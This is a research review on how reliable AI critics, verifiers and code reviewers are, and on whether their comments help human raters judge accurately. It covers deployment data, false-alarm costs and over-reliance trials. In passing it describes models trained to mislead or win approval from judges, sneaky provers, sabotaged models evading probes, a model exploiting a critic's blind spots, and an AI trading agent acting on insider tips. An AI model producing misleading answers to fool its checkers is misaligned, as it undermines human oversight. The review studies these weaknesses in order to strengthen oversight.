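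The test has to use the same questions at every level of N. A model rarely gets an easy question wrong 32 times, so a test that uses whatever questions are available at each level will have harder questions at high N, and recall may fall for that reason alone. Kirchner and colleagues handled a similar issue by using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, so that the prover's improvement wouldn't make the verifier look better than it was.

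Attempts to mislead a judge can fail to test it without anyone noticing. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) asked a model for subtly wrong code, but most of the code was right, so a judge that accepted it had made no mistake. The researchers then showed the model the judge's score after each of four revisions. The code got worse, and the judge's average score also fell, from 0.68 to 0.57. Neither attempt seriously tested the judge. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where the verifier's score counts for so little in the total reward that the model has no incentive to exploit it. A flat curve suggests that a critic is reliable only if the selected answers convinced someone else, such as unaided raters or a weaker critic.

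The false-alarm rate matters because training can make a critic flag polished answers even when they are correct. Suppose retraining raises recall on misleading answers from 40% to 70%, but raises false alarms on equally polished correct answers from 10% to 40%. The critic catches more errors, but each flag is weaker evidence for the rater because it multiplies the odds of an error by 1.75 instead of 4. Testing the critic only on clumsily written correct answers would hide the rise in false alarms.

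Style can also mislead the critic during retraining. In Kirchner and colleagues' first round, a very small classifier could tell almost perfectly which solutions came from the prover's sneaky role, apparently from their surface features. By the last round, it did no better than chance. A verifier trained on the first-round solutions could score well by recognising their style without checking any mathematics. Testing verifiers on misleading answers from new sources helps reveal such shortcuts. When Kirchner and colleagues trained verifiers against a prover rewarded only for high scores, the verifiers became more robust to that prover, but only sometimes to other kinds of prover.

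One round of retraining isn't enough either, because the next model trained on the critic's verdicts will learn to make whatever errors the critic still misses. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for coordinating AI agents, recommends continually measuring each verifier's error rates and bringing in held-out verifiers when its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones declines. The recommendation rests on an engineering argument rather than an experiment, but it fits what Kirchner and colleagues saw.

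### Whether the tests resemble real failures

Answers made to mislead in a laboratory may differ from errors that occur in practice, so a critic could do well on one and badly on the other. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) shows that this mismatch can lead developers to choose the wrong model. It compared two ways of choosing a verifier for claims about videos. One used false claims that simply denied an event, and the other used false claims closely matched to the true ones. On new matched claims, the verifier chosen with denials was 54% accurate and the one chosen with matched claims was 64% accurate. In a sample of 100 wrong answers from a model, 73 got some of the content wrong and only 3 denied the event, so the denials did not represent real errors well.

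Wen and colleagues found a larger gap. An earlier probe had detected flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. A similar probe did little better than guessing on their own model, which had learned to win approval without being told to mislead. A critic that does well against a model told to write wrong answers could likewise fail against a model given no such instruction.

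The objection is strongest against errors written deliberately for a test. It is weaker against selection, because the wrong answers in a best-of-32 test are the model's own. The test only changes which of those errors reach the critic, much as a developer does by keeping the answers that pass. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* likewise argues that only a model's own errors can reveal the blind spots it shares with a verifier. Training a model to win approval is less realistic, and the dispute over truncated passages shows how easily an artificial detail can produce the effect. Such training is still useful for finding weaknesses, as long as nobody treats the resulting recall as an estimate of recall in ordinary use.

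Even with selection, the test still depends on an answer key, and a critic's curve on school mathematics or multiple-choice questions may not carry over to tasks without one.

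## Critics in daily use and the cost of false alarms, 2025 and 2026

A critic used on real work has no answer key or planted errors to score it against, and its busy readers can stop reading its comments. OpenAI's code reviewer is a well-documented case. It is part of Codex, the company's coding agent, and comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI.

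Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, reasoning that people bypass a safety tool if it is slow or noisy. They made the opposite choice for the automated checks they use when training models to write code, where catching errors matters more than avoiding false alarms. Those checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer intended.

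Giving the critic more context removes some of the guesswork. Most earlier systems saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. Given only the changes, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code, and training it specifically for review helped further. Instructions alone can't produce both improvements, because telling the model to report everything it finds raises recall but lowers precision.

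### What a comment is worth

Trębacz and colleagues want the critic to post a comment only if its expected benefit outweighs its expected costs:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The CriticGPT team had plotted a curve of the available trade-offs but did not know which point on it was best. This formula gives the best point once we have values for the time lost and saved. OpenAI gives no such values, but *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that developers at Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes checking each alarm from conventional bug-finding software. If checking a comment takes 15 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 5, and a correct comment saves two hours of later debugging, then a comment is worth posting when its chance of being correct is above (15 + 5) / (120 + 5) = 16%.

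For a minor flaw that would waste only 20 minutes later, the threshold is 80%. If the flaw would waste 10 minutes, even a comment that is certainly correct isn't worth posting, because checking it takes longer than that. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that correct comments about style can have negative value.

At Tencent, 76% of the alarms in the final dataset were false, and the share was above 90% when the researchers included cases they had dropped for lack of context. With the times assumed here, the average alarm would save 10 minutes if 76% were false and lose 7.5 minutes if 90% were false.

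Now suppose that a batch of pull requests contains 40 bugs, and a developer can choose between a cautious and a thorough setting.

| | Cautious | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 16 | 28 |
| False alarms | 4 | 84 |
| Precision | 80% | 25% |
| Minutes saved if a bug costs two hours | 1,600 | 1,260 |
| Minutes saved if a bug costs four hours | 3,520 | 4,620 |

With two-hour bugs, the cautious setting is better because the 92 comments that the thorough setting adds contain only 12 bugs. That is a precision of 13%, below the 16% threshold, even though the thorough setting's overall precision is 25%. With four-hour bugs, the threshold drops to about 8%, so the extra comments are worth having.

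But if false alarms lead developers to read only half of the thorough critic's comments, its saving drops to 2,310 minutes, and the cautious setting is better again. The formula values each comment separately, so it omits this effect, which is OpenAI's main argument for precision. Raters whose job is to check answers may be less free to ignore a critic that raises many false alarms, so the best setting for them could be more thorough.

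Existing tools differ widely in how they balance finding more problems against raising fewer false alarms. On a benchmark of pull requests, *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which presents a competing tool, measured a recall of 5% and a precision of 28% for Codex. Some versions of Claude Code had a recall of 23% to 29% but a precision of only 7% to 8%. These precision figures may be too low, because the benchmark counts a comment as correct only if it matches one on a reference list.

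### How often people act on the comments

OpenAI reports that authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and that more than 80% of reactions to comments are positive. The reactions are weak evidence, because the people who leave them may not be typical and OpenAI doesn't report how many comments received one. In one trial by Atlassian, a software company, engineers rated comments in only 4% of the critic's ordinary runs.

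Code changes are better evidence, and other researchers have measured them too. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, followed Atlassian's critic for a year. Nearly all of its researchers work for Atlassian. Three other studies examined public projects on GitHub. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classified developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular review tool. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how many discussions developers had marked as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) checked whether code suggested by a critic ended up in the project.

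| Study | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The next update changes the commented lines | 38.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepts the comment | 36.4% of comments with a reply |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, depending on the tool |
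| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopts code close to the suggestion | 16.6% |

The tools and projects differ, so the definitions don't explain the whole range. Still, a figure such as "half of comments accepted" means little without a definition of "accepted". Comparing the critic with human reviewers by the same definition is more informative, but the results conflict. At Atlassian, human comments led to changes 44.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the critic's. In Zhong and colleagues' data, projects adopted 56.5% of human suggestions, more than three times the rate for AI suggestions. One possible reason for the difference is that Atlassian posts only the critic comments that seem likely to lead to a change.

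### What acceptance leaves out

A flaw can remain after the line containing it has changed. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less but accepts −3. Reformatting the line changes it without fixing the flaw, and a later fix might reject negative numbers but still accept zero. In Alenezi's test of 441 such concerns in artificial project histories, a rule that treated a flaw as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the flaw was still present. The histories deliberately included partial fixes and flaws that came back, so the error rate in real projects could be much lower.

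Developers may also accept comments that do little good. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions slightly increased code complexity on average, while human suggestions slightly reduced it. The difference could simply reflect the different kinds of problems that AI and human reviewers point out, since adding a missing check makes code longer and more complex.

Developers sometimes reject valid comments. They rejected 56.3% of the CodeRabbit comments they replied to. Lin and colleagues classified 43.3% of these rejected comments as false alarms and 42.0% as valid points that clashed with the developer's preferences or a deliberate choice, such as leaving error handling out of a prototype. False alarms therefore made up about 24% of the comments with replies, less than half the rejection rate.

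Even the 24% depends on the developers being right. Trębacz said in a talk that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and realized it was correct only after an hour of close study. Developers can also accept advice without marking the discussion as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved, and found that developers had accepted the advice in 114 of them and that the suggestion was incorrect in only 67.

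Developers replied to 9% of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments, and those who replied may have been unusually annoyed or interested. When a developer didn't reply, they may have fixed the problem, disagreed with the comment, or never read it.

The most serious gap in acceptance rates is that they don't count errors nobody flagged. This weakens one of OpenAI's conclusions. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews code, Trębacz and colleagues wanted to know whether it was missing its own errors. They found that authors made changes after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for those written by people, and concluded that the reviewer remained similarly effective. But these figures cover only the errors it flagged. Their separate test of missed errors included only issues that people had already confirmed. On those issues, the reviewer's recall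 was consistently higher for human-written code, and it dropped faster for Codex's code when the reviewer had less time to think.

Bugs found after a review can reveal some of the errors it missed. OpenAI says fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes later, but it gives no figures. At Atlassian, pull requests with comments from the critic had 35.6% fewer human comments than those without. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret this as a lighter workload. They may be right, but people who rely too much on the critic would also write fewer comments. Counting later bugs in both groups would help distinguish the two explanations.

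Merge rates for whole pull requests are harder to interpret. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, a short peer-reviewed study, that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. They attribute the gap to noisy comments, because in 60.2% of the abandoned AI-only requests, most comments contained no keywords for serious problems. But they didn't measure noise in the merged requests, where it might have been just as common. People may also skip reviewing changes they never intend to merge.

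### Why developers still need usage data

Data from daily use can correct misleading results from fixed tests. On Atlassian's benchmark of 2,068 code changes with comments by human reviewers, only 4% of its critic's comments made a similar point to a human comment in about the same place. In practice, more than a third of the critic's comments led to changes, so the human comments were probably a very incomplete list of the real problems.

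Deployment also exposed inconsistencies in datasets that OpenAI had trusted. Trębacz said that even the experienced engineers hired to evaluate comments found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct, because they had not written the code and didn't have to maintain it. Developers who wrote the code know what it was supposed to do and have a reason to investigate. When they do investigate, their responses may be better ground truth for precision than the hired engineers' labels.

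Usage becomes a less reliable measure once developers optimise for it. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe a filter that learned from more than 50,000 past comments which ones were likely to lead to a change, and Atlassian says it optimises its selection of comments for the share that do. Suppose a critic posts 60 comments about typos, of which authors act on 70%, and 40 about design flaws, of which they act on 30%. The overall rate is 54%. Dropping every comment about design would raise the rate to 70% but make the critic worse, because it would no longer point out design flaws.

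Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of a discussion being resolved was whether the comment included code the developer could apply directly. Discussions of long, complex comments were resolved less often. A filter trained on such data may learn to favor easy fixes over important ones.

### Estimating how many answers are flawed

A developer may also want to know how common errors are, including those the critic misses. If the critic's recall and false-alarm rate are known, the share of answers that it flags is enough for an estimate. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the flags come from two sources:

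flag rate = share flawed × recall + share sound × false-alarm rate

Since the share of sound answers is 1 minus the share of flawed ones, this rearranges to:

share flawed = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If the critic flags 24% of answers, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the estimated share of flawed answers is (24 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 20%. In 1,000 answers, the critic would correctly flag 160 of the 200 flawed ones and wrongly flag 80 of the 800 sound ones, for a total of 240 flags. The formula corrects the total for missed flaws and false alarms, but it doesn't identify which answers are flawed. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges.

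It fails if the critic's error rates change after measurement. In the table below, the developer always assumes a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Answers truly flawed | What has changed | Flag rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nothing | 24% | 20% |
| 20% | Recall has dropped to 60% | 20% | 14% |
| 20% | False alarms have risen to 15% | 28% | 26% |
| 2% | Nothing | 11.4% | 2% |
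| 2% | Recall has dropped to 60% | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| 2% | False alarms have risen to 15% | 16.3% | 9% |

When few answers are flawed, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a modest rise in the false-alarm rate can look like a large rise in errors. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* for a related method that combines the judge's flags with a small set of human labels. They also show that if the assumed rates are wrong, collecting more data makes the estimate look more precise without removing the bias.

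A drop in recall is dangerous because it can look like an improvement in the code. If a critic misses more errors in AI-written code than in human-written code, as OpenAI's test suggests, its flag rate may fall as developers use more AI, even if the code is no better.

Mistakes in the assumed rates also matter more for weak critics, because the formula divides by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate. Flagging an extra 5% of answers raises the estimate by about 7 points if that difference is 70 points, and by 50 points if it is 10.

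Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same error rates for two models can reverse their ranking when developers compare them. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With shared error rates, the formula estimated that Gemma was 33 points behind with one AI judge and 22 with another. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. A method that used separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

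The "known" rates may also be uncertain, because someone has to decide which answers are sound. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) calculated what share of a critic's rejections would be of correct code if 10% of programs were defective. The share was 59.2% using one set of labels and 34.7% using rates based on adjudicated cases.

Shen and colleagues therefore use the human labels to set a plausible range for each rate instead of a single value. If the critic flagged 10 of 100 answers that people judged sound, its false-alarm rate is probably between about 7% and 14%. If its recall is 80% and it flags 24% of all answers, putting these limits into the simple formula gives an estimate that 15% to 23% of answers are flawed. If it flags 11.4%, the estimate is 0% to 6%, which is too wide to tell whether rare errors have become twice as common. Their full method makes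 better use of the labels and reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Estimating the rates separately for answers with higher and lower judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

People have to label some of the answers that the critic passed, or they can't detect a drop in recall. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. With 2% of answers flawed and a recall of 80%, only 4 of the 886 unflagged answers in every 1,000 contain an error, so people would have to check more than 4,000 unflagged answers to find about 20 misses. Planting errors in live work would take less effort, but someone would have to remove them afterwards, and the result would again depend on whether the planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones.

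## Whether critic scores predict rater accuracy, trials of 2025 and 2026

Trials on questions with known answers can measure whether a critic's comments help people judge more accurately, both when the assistant is right and when it is wrong. Data from daily use can show how often people act on the comments, but not whether their accuracy improves as a result, because nobody knows the correct judgement.

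### Sending the doubtful cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. Its 1,918 test items were sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's assistant, had given to users. Three specially trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as ground truth. The raters were online workers who had not been selected for fact-checking skill but could search the web.

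The AI fact-checker works much like a critic, though it also explains why sound sentences are sound. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Its verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of several raters.

The team calculated the model's confidence from repeated runs instead of asking the model for it. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted results and took the most common verdict among the rest. The confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 33 runs remained (about the average) and 20 of them returned "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence. The confidence can't fall below 50%, because there are only two possible verdicts, and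 it was fairly well calibrated.

They then let people decide the 280 sentences where the confidence was 62% or lower, and kept the model's verdict on the rest. On those 280, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, a difference of about 30 sentences. This raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the measured gain may be slightly too high, though routing at a range of other thresholds also beat the model alone. Routing worked because people's accuracy fell less than the model's on the sentences where the model was unsure. If both had fallen equally, even perfectly calibrated confidence would not have helped decide who should judge each sentence.

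### One assistant shown in nine ways

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model could help people judge the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. They split raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. Nine groups each saw a different selection of the model's output, and the tenth got no help. The table gives the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

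| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Evidence alone helped raters when the model was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than they would have done alone. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit.

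Every version used the same model, whose verdicts were right on 60.5% of these sentences. Raters' accuracy still ranged from 64.9% to 73.3% depending on what they saw, so a developer could not have predicted from the model's accuracy alone which version would help.

Calibration did not prevent the harm either. One version showed raters the model's confidence along with its reasoning and verdicts. For these sentences the confidence was never above 62%, correctly indicating that the verdicts were not much better than chance. Raters still over-relied on the model, despite several warnings that its output could be misleading. However, the confidence scores here were too close together to help raters tell right verdicts from wrong ones. At most, they could have led raters to trust the model less in general.

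The harm from showing verdicts with reasoning is better established than the benefit of showing evidence. The harm was highly significant and recurred when the team offered raters a bonus for accuracy. The overall benefit of evidence had a p-value of 0.023 and was the only one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group to reach significance. If the comparisons were independent and no version had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about one in five. With the bonus, raters who saw the evidence were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than raters who didn't, a difference that was not significant.

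Evidence plausibly misleads people less because the quotations a model finds may still be sound when its verdict is wrong, and a rater who reads them without the verdict can draw a better conclusion. Si and colleagues found in 2023 that people over-relied on ChatGPT's explanations but not on Wikipedia passages. Another version in the new trial showed raters one model output for the sentence's accuracy and one against it, much like a debate. These raters did not over-rely on the model, but they also gained nothing when it was right. They may have ignored the text because they had twice as much to read as any other group.

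The best version depends on how often the model is right about the sentences raters see. If the figures in the table held at other levels of accuracy, verdicts with reasoning would beat evidence alone once the model was right more than about 74% of the time. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the equivalent figure was about 70%. Routing removes the sentences on which the model is most often right, so it also removes the cases where showing its verdict is most useful. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues also found that some of the other versions did better than evidence alone on sentences where the model was more confident.

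### The same help for more practised raters

To get enough ratings for majority votes, the team repeated the evidence version with more people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% without assistance. But the unassisted figure came from the first round of the study, while this run was open to people who had taken part before, so practice could explain some of the two-point gain.

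A later round makes this more likely. Unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences in that round, up from 75.1% in the first. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, though better raters may also have been more likely to return. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Routing was now 90.3% accurate with unassisted raters and 90.5% accurate with raters who saw the evidence.

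For these more practised raters, the full display of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. It had made no significant difference to the earlier raters' overall accuracy. The result resembles that of the mammography trial, in which detection software seemed to help less skilled readers and hinder the most skilled. It also means that a test of an assistant can go out of date even if the assistant doesn't change, because the raters get better.

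### Knowing that the model is usually right

In Jain and colleagues' trial, the help was worst when the model was wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a likely cause, that people know the model is usually right and read its output accordingly. They recruited 192 people to answer hard questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the web and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

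Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had sent the model more than one message. Much of the gain might therefore come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

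A rough calculation supports this. People alone scored 57% on questions with four options, as they would if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had instead accepted the answers of a model that was right 66% of the time whenever they didn't know, they would have scored about 81%. They actually scored 75%. The 81% estimate is generous because it assumes that people know what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't. But the calculation means that people can score higher than the model without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones, which raters need to do when they have no answer of their own.

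### Similar overall accuracy, fewer corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested assistance on a wider range of judgements. Their 3,957 items came from eight datasets and included questions about whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of several claims about a culture were true. The 416 people they recruited online gave 35,613 judgements. For each item, three people judged without help, three with one kind of help and three with another. Each group's most common answer counted as its answer.

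One kind of help was a list of up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The list was in random order and omitted the model's confidence, to make raters less likely to defer to its top answer. For the other kind, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks, completed the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but this average combines a gain and a loss. The table compares each kind of help with the answers the same model gave on its own. The figures for cases where the model was right are calculated from the published totals.

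| Help | Compared with | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| None | Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Raters help a developer who already has the model's answers only when they correct its mistakes, and assisted raters did this much less often. If a developer could always pick the right answer when either Sonnet or the raters had given it, 78.0% of the final answers would be right with unassisted raters. With raters who had seen the candidate answers, about 72% would be right, although those raters were almost as accurate overall.

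In one item, an AI trading agent had bought shares after insider tips, and its report to its manager mentioned the tips. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. The three raters who saw the candidate answers, which included a reason for each side, all chose "deceptive", but they were less confident than the unassisted raters were in the correct answer. This suggests they had doubts but followed the model anyway. In the deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

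Subtasks could mislead in a less obvious way. In one case, Gemini had to judge which of two replies to a user was better. It answered a series of smaller questions, such as which reply was more empathetic, and every answer favored the reply the user had not preferred. These answers mostly restated the model's preference, though they looked like careful analysis. In the culture dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mainly reviewing its answers.

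### Limits of the comparison

The study doesn't establish that the help caused these changes. Different people worked in each condition, and the researchers have no records of random assignment. The groups were also small in some datasets. Both kinds of help seemed to raise accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on a set of 120 questions about bias and fairness, but only 13 people had judged these questions without help.

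The models' answers in the table may also differ from the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting raters. On one of those datasets, candidate answers lowered raters' accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of the harm may therefore come from poor advice rather than from how raters used it.

A mistake in counting can also reverse such a comparison. In one dataset, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven unassisted judgements per question and only three assisted ones, which made the help look harmful until they removed the extra judgements. A larger group votes more accurately. If each person is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and they judge independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. In another dataset, the team's software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because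 people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none of the answers given with subtasks, where the form restricted what people could type, so the subtasks looked much more helpful than they were.

Neither kind of help was a critique, which is the most important limit here. Candidate answers and completed subtasks push a rater towards a particular answer, whereas a critic that lists flaws pushes towards rejection and may say nothing about an error it misses. Raters could therefore respond differently to critiques, although the fact-checking trial, where the help was closer to a critique, found similar over-reliance.

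### Why better calibration did not find more errors

Shi and colleagues also tried to combine the raters' answers with the models', as Jain and colleagues had done. They tested 260 setups, which varied the dataset, the confidence measure, the method of adjusting the confidence, and the pairing of model and raters. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each setup after seeing the test results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those of the raters or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

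Adjusting the models' stated confidence reduced its calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.09 across all datasets combined. But routing depends on discrimination, which an adjustment cannot improve if it keeps the values in the same order. The AUROC of the stated confidence was only 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

A model can also be well calibrated across several datasets combined but poorly calibrated on each one. Suppose it gives every answer a confidence of 90%, and is right 90% of the time on one dataset and 40% on another of the same size. Replacing 90% with 65% everywhere brings the overall calibration error to zero, but the confidence is then off by 25 points on both datasets. Shi and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which the calibration error within single datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18 after the adjustment. A rater who works on one kind of task would face this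 larger error, not the overall one.

Even a confidence measure that is good at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones doesn't show whether a person or the model would do better. When Sonnet gave inconsistent answers to questions about culture, people were right in 33 of their disagreements with it and Sonnet in 17. When its answers to a set of reasoning questions were inconsistent, people were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17. Sending every doubtful case to people would have raised accuracy on the culture questions and lowered it on the reasoning questions.

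Another weakness of confidence based on repeated runs is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Shi and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, five times on transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their task. It gave the same answer all five times for 62% of the transcripts, and the AUROC of its agreement with itself was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to raters would keep these repeated mistakes from them, even though they are the errors raters most need to catch.

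Jain and colleagues may have had more success because they worked on a single task, where the model's confidence was well calibrated and people had a clear advantage on the doubtful cases. They also chose their threshold on the test data, while Shi and colleagues fitted theirs on separate items.

### Errors planted in the assistant's output

Assistants tend to be wrong on harder questions, so comparing cases where an assistant is right with cases where it is wrong also tends to compare easier questions with harder ones. Experimenters can avoid this by altering the assistant's output themselves. *EduPanel*, which presents an AI judge of teaching videos, did this with 12 experts who each rated 12 videos on ten criteria.

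The experts first gave each video scores from 1 to 5 on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points and kept the 26 changes that an expert could check from the video alone. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

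The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, and their catch rate rose from 29% for errors two points off to 55% for errors four points off. Their agreement ratings separated planted errors from correct scores with an AUROC of 0.77, which measures how well the experts could judge the assistant, not how well the assistant could judge the videos. The researchers had removed errors that required outside knowledge to detect, so the experts might do worse on the assistant's natural errors.

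Experts seldom changed their scores, revising 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Keeping one's own score is often the right response to a planted error, so there was little sign of the over-reliance seen in the other trials. But experts also often did not follow correct advice. For example, all 12 had accepted a biology video that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, an error the AI correctly pointed out.

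On the unaltered scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. The true gain may be smaller, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. Against references made without them, the gain was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. Also, no group rated the videos twice without the AI, so some of the improvement could come from a second look.

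The experts may have resisted wrong advice because they judged first, though they also knew more about the task than the online raters did. In *Beyond AI advice*, people similarly rejected 80% of the wrong advice that conflicted with their own judgement, along with most of the correct advice.

The same study examined an alternative in which people never see the AI's advice. One person and the AI judge separately, and when they disagree, a second person decides. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, as calculated from existing judgements. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The method still improved accuracy overall because the AI was usually right. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

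### Sensitivity and strictness

A rater who starts to reject more answers may have become better at spotting errors, or may only have become stricter. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- strictness: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means flawed and sound answers are easier to tell apart. A negative c means the judge leans toward rejecting answers, and a positive c means the judge leans toward accepting them.

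A critic with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d′ of about 1.7, as does a critic with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 34%. The two distinguish errors from correct work about equally well, and the second has a higher recall only because it objects more readily.

The same calculation applies to people judging an assistant. The experts in the EduPanel study had a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72. They were fairly reluctant to object. If they had been neutral, with the same sensitivity, they would have caught about 71% of the planted errors and objected to 29% of the correct scores. Telling them to be more suspicious might therefore have raised their catch rate a lot without making them better at recognising mistakes.

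Some of the results from Shi and colleagues also look like a change in strictness. Without help, people judging detailed plans for household robots correctly refused 89.7% of the unsafe plans. They refused 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. They were more accurate on safe plans with help, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study language models that check another model's work. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements, giving 4,551 usable judgements on 19 tasks. The models could always see the evidence of any error. The researchers varied how much detail the recommendation included about the checking supposedly behind it. The table gives the averages for cases where the customer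 reviews used as evidence did not name the restaurant they described.

| Account of the checking | Errors rejected | Correct work rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |

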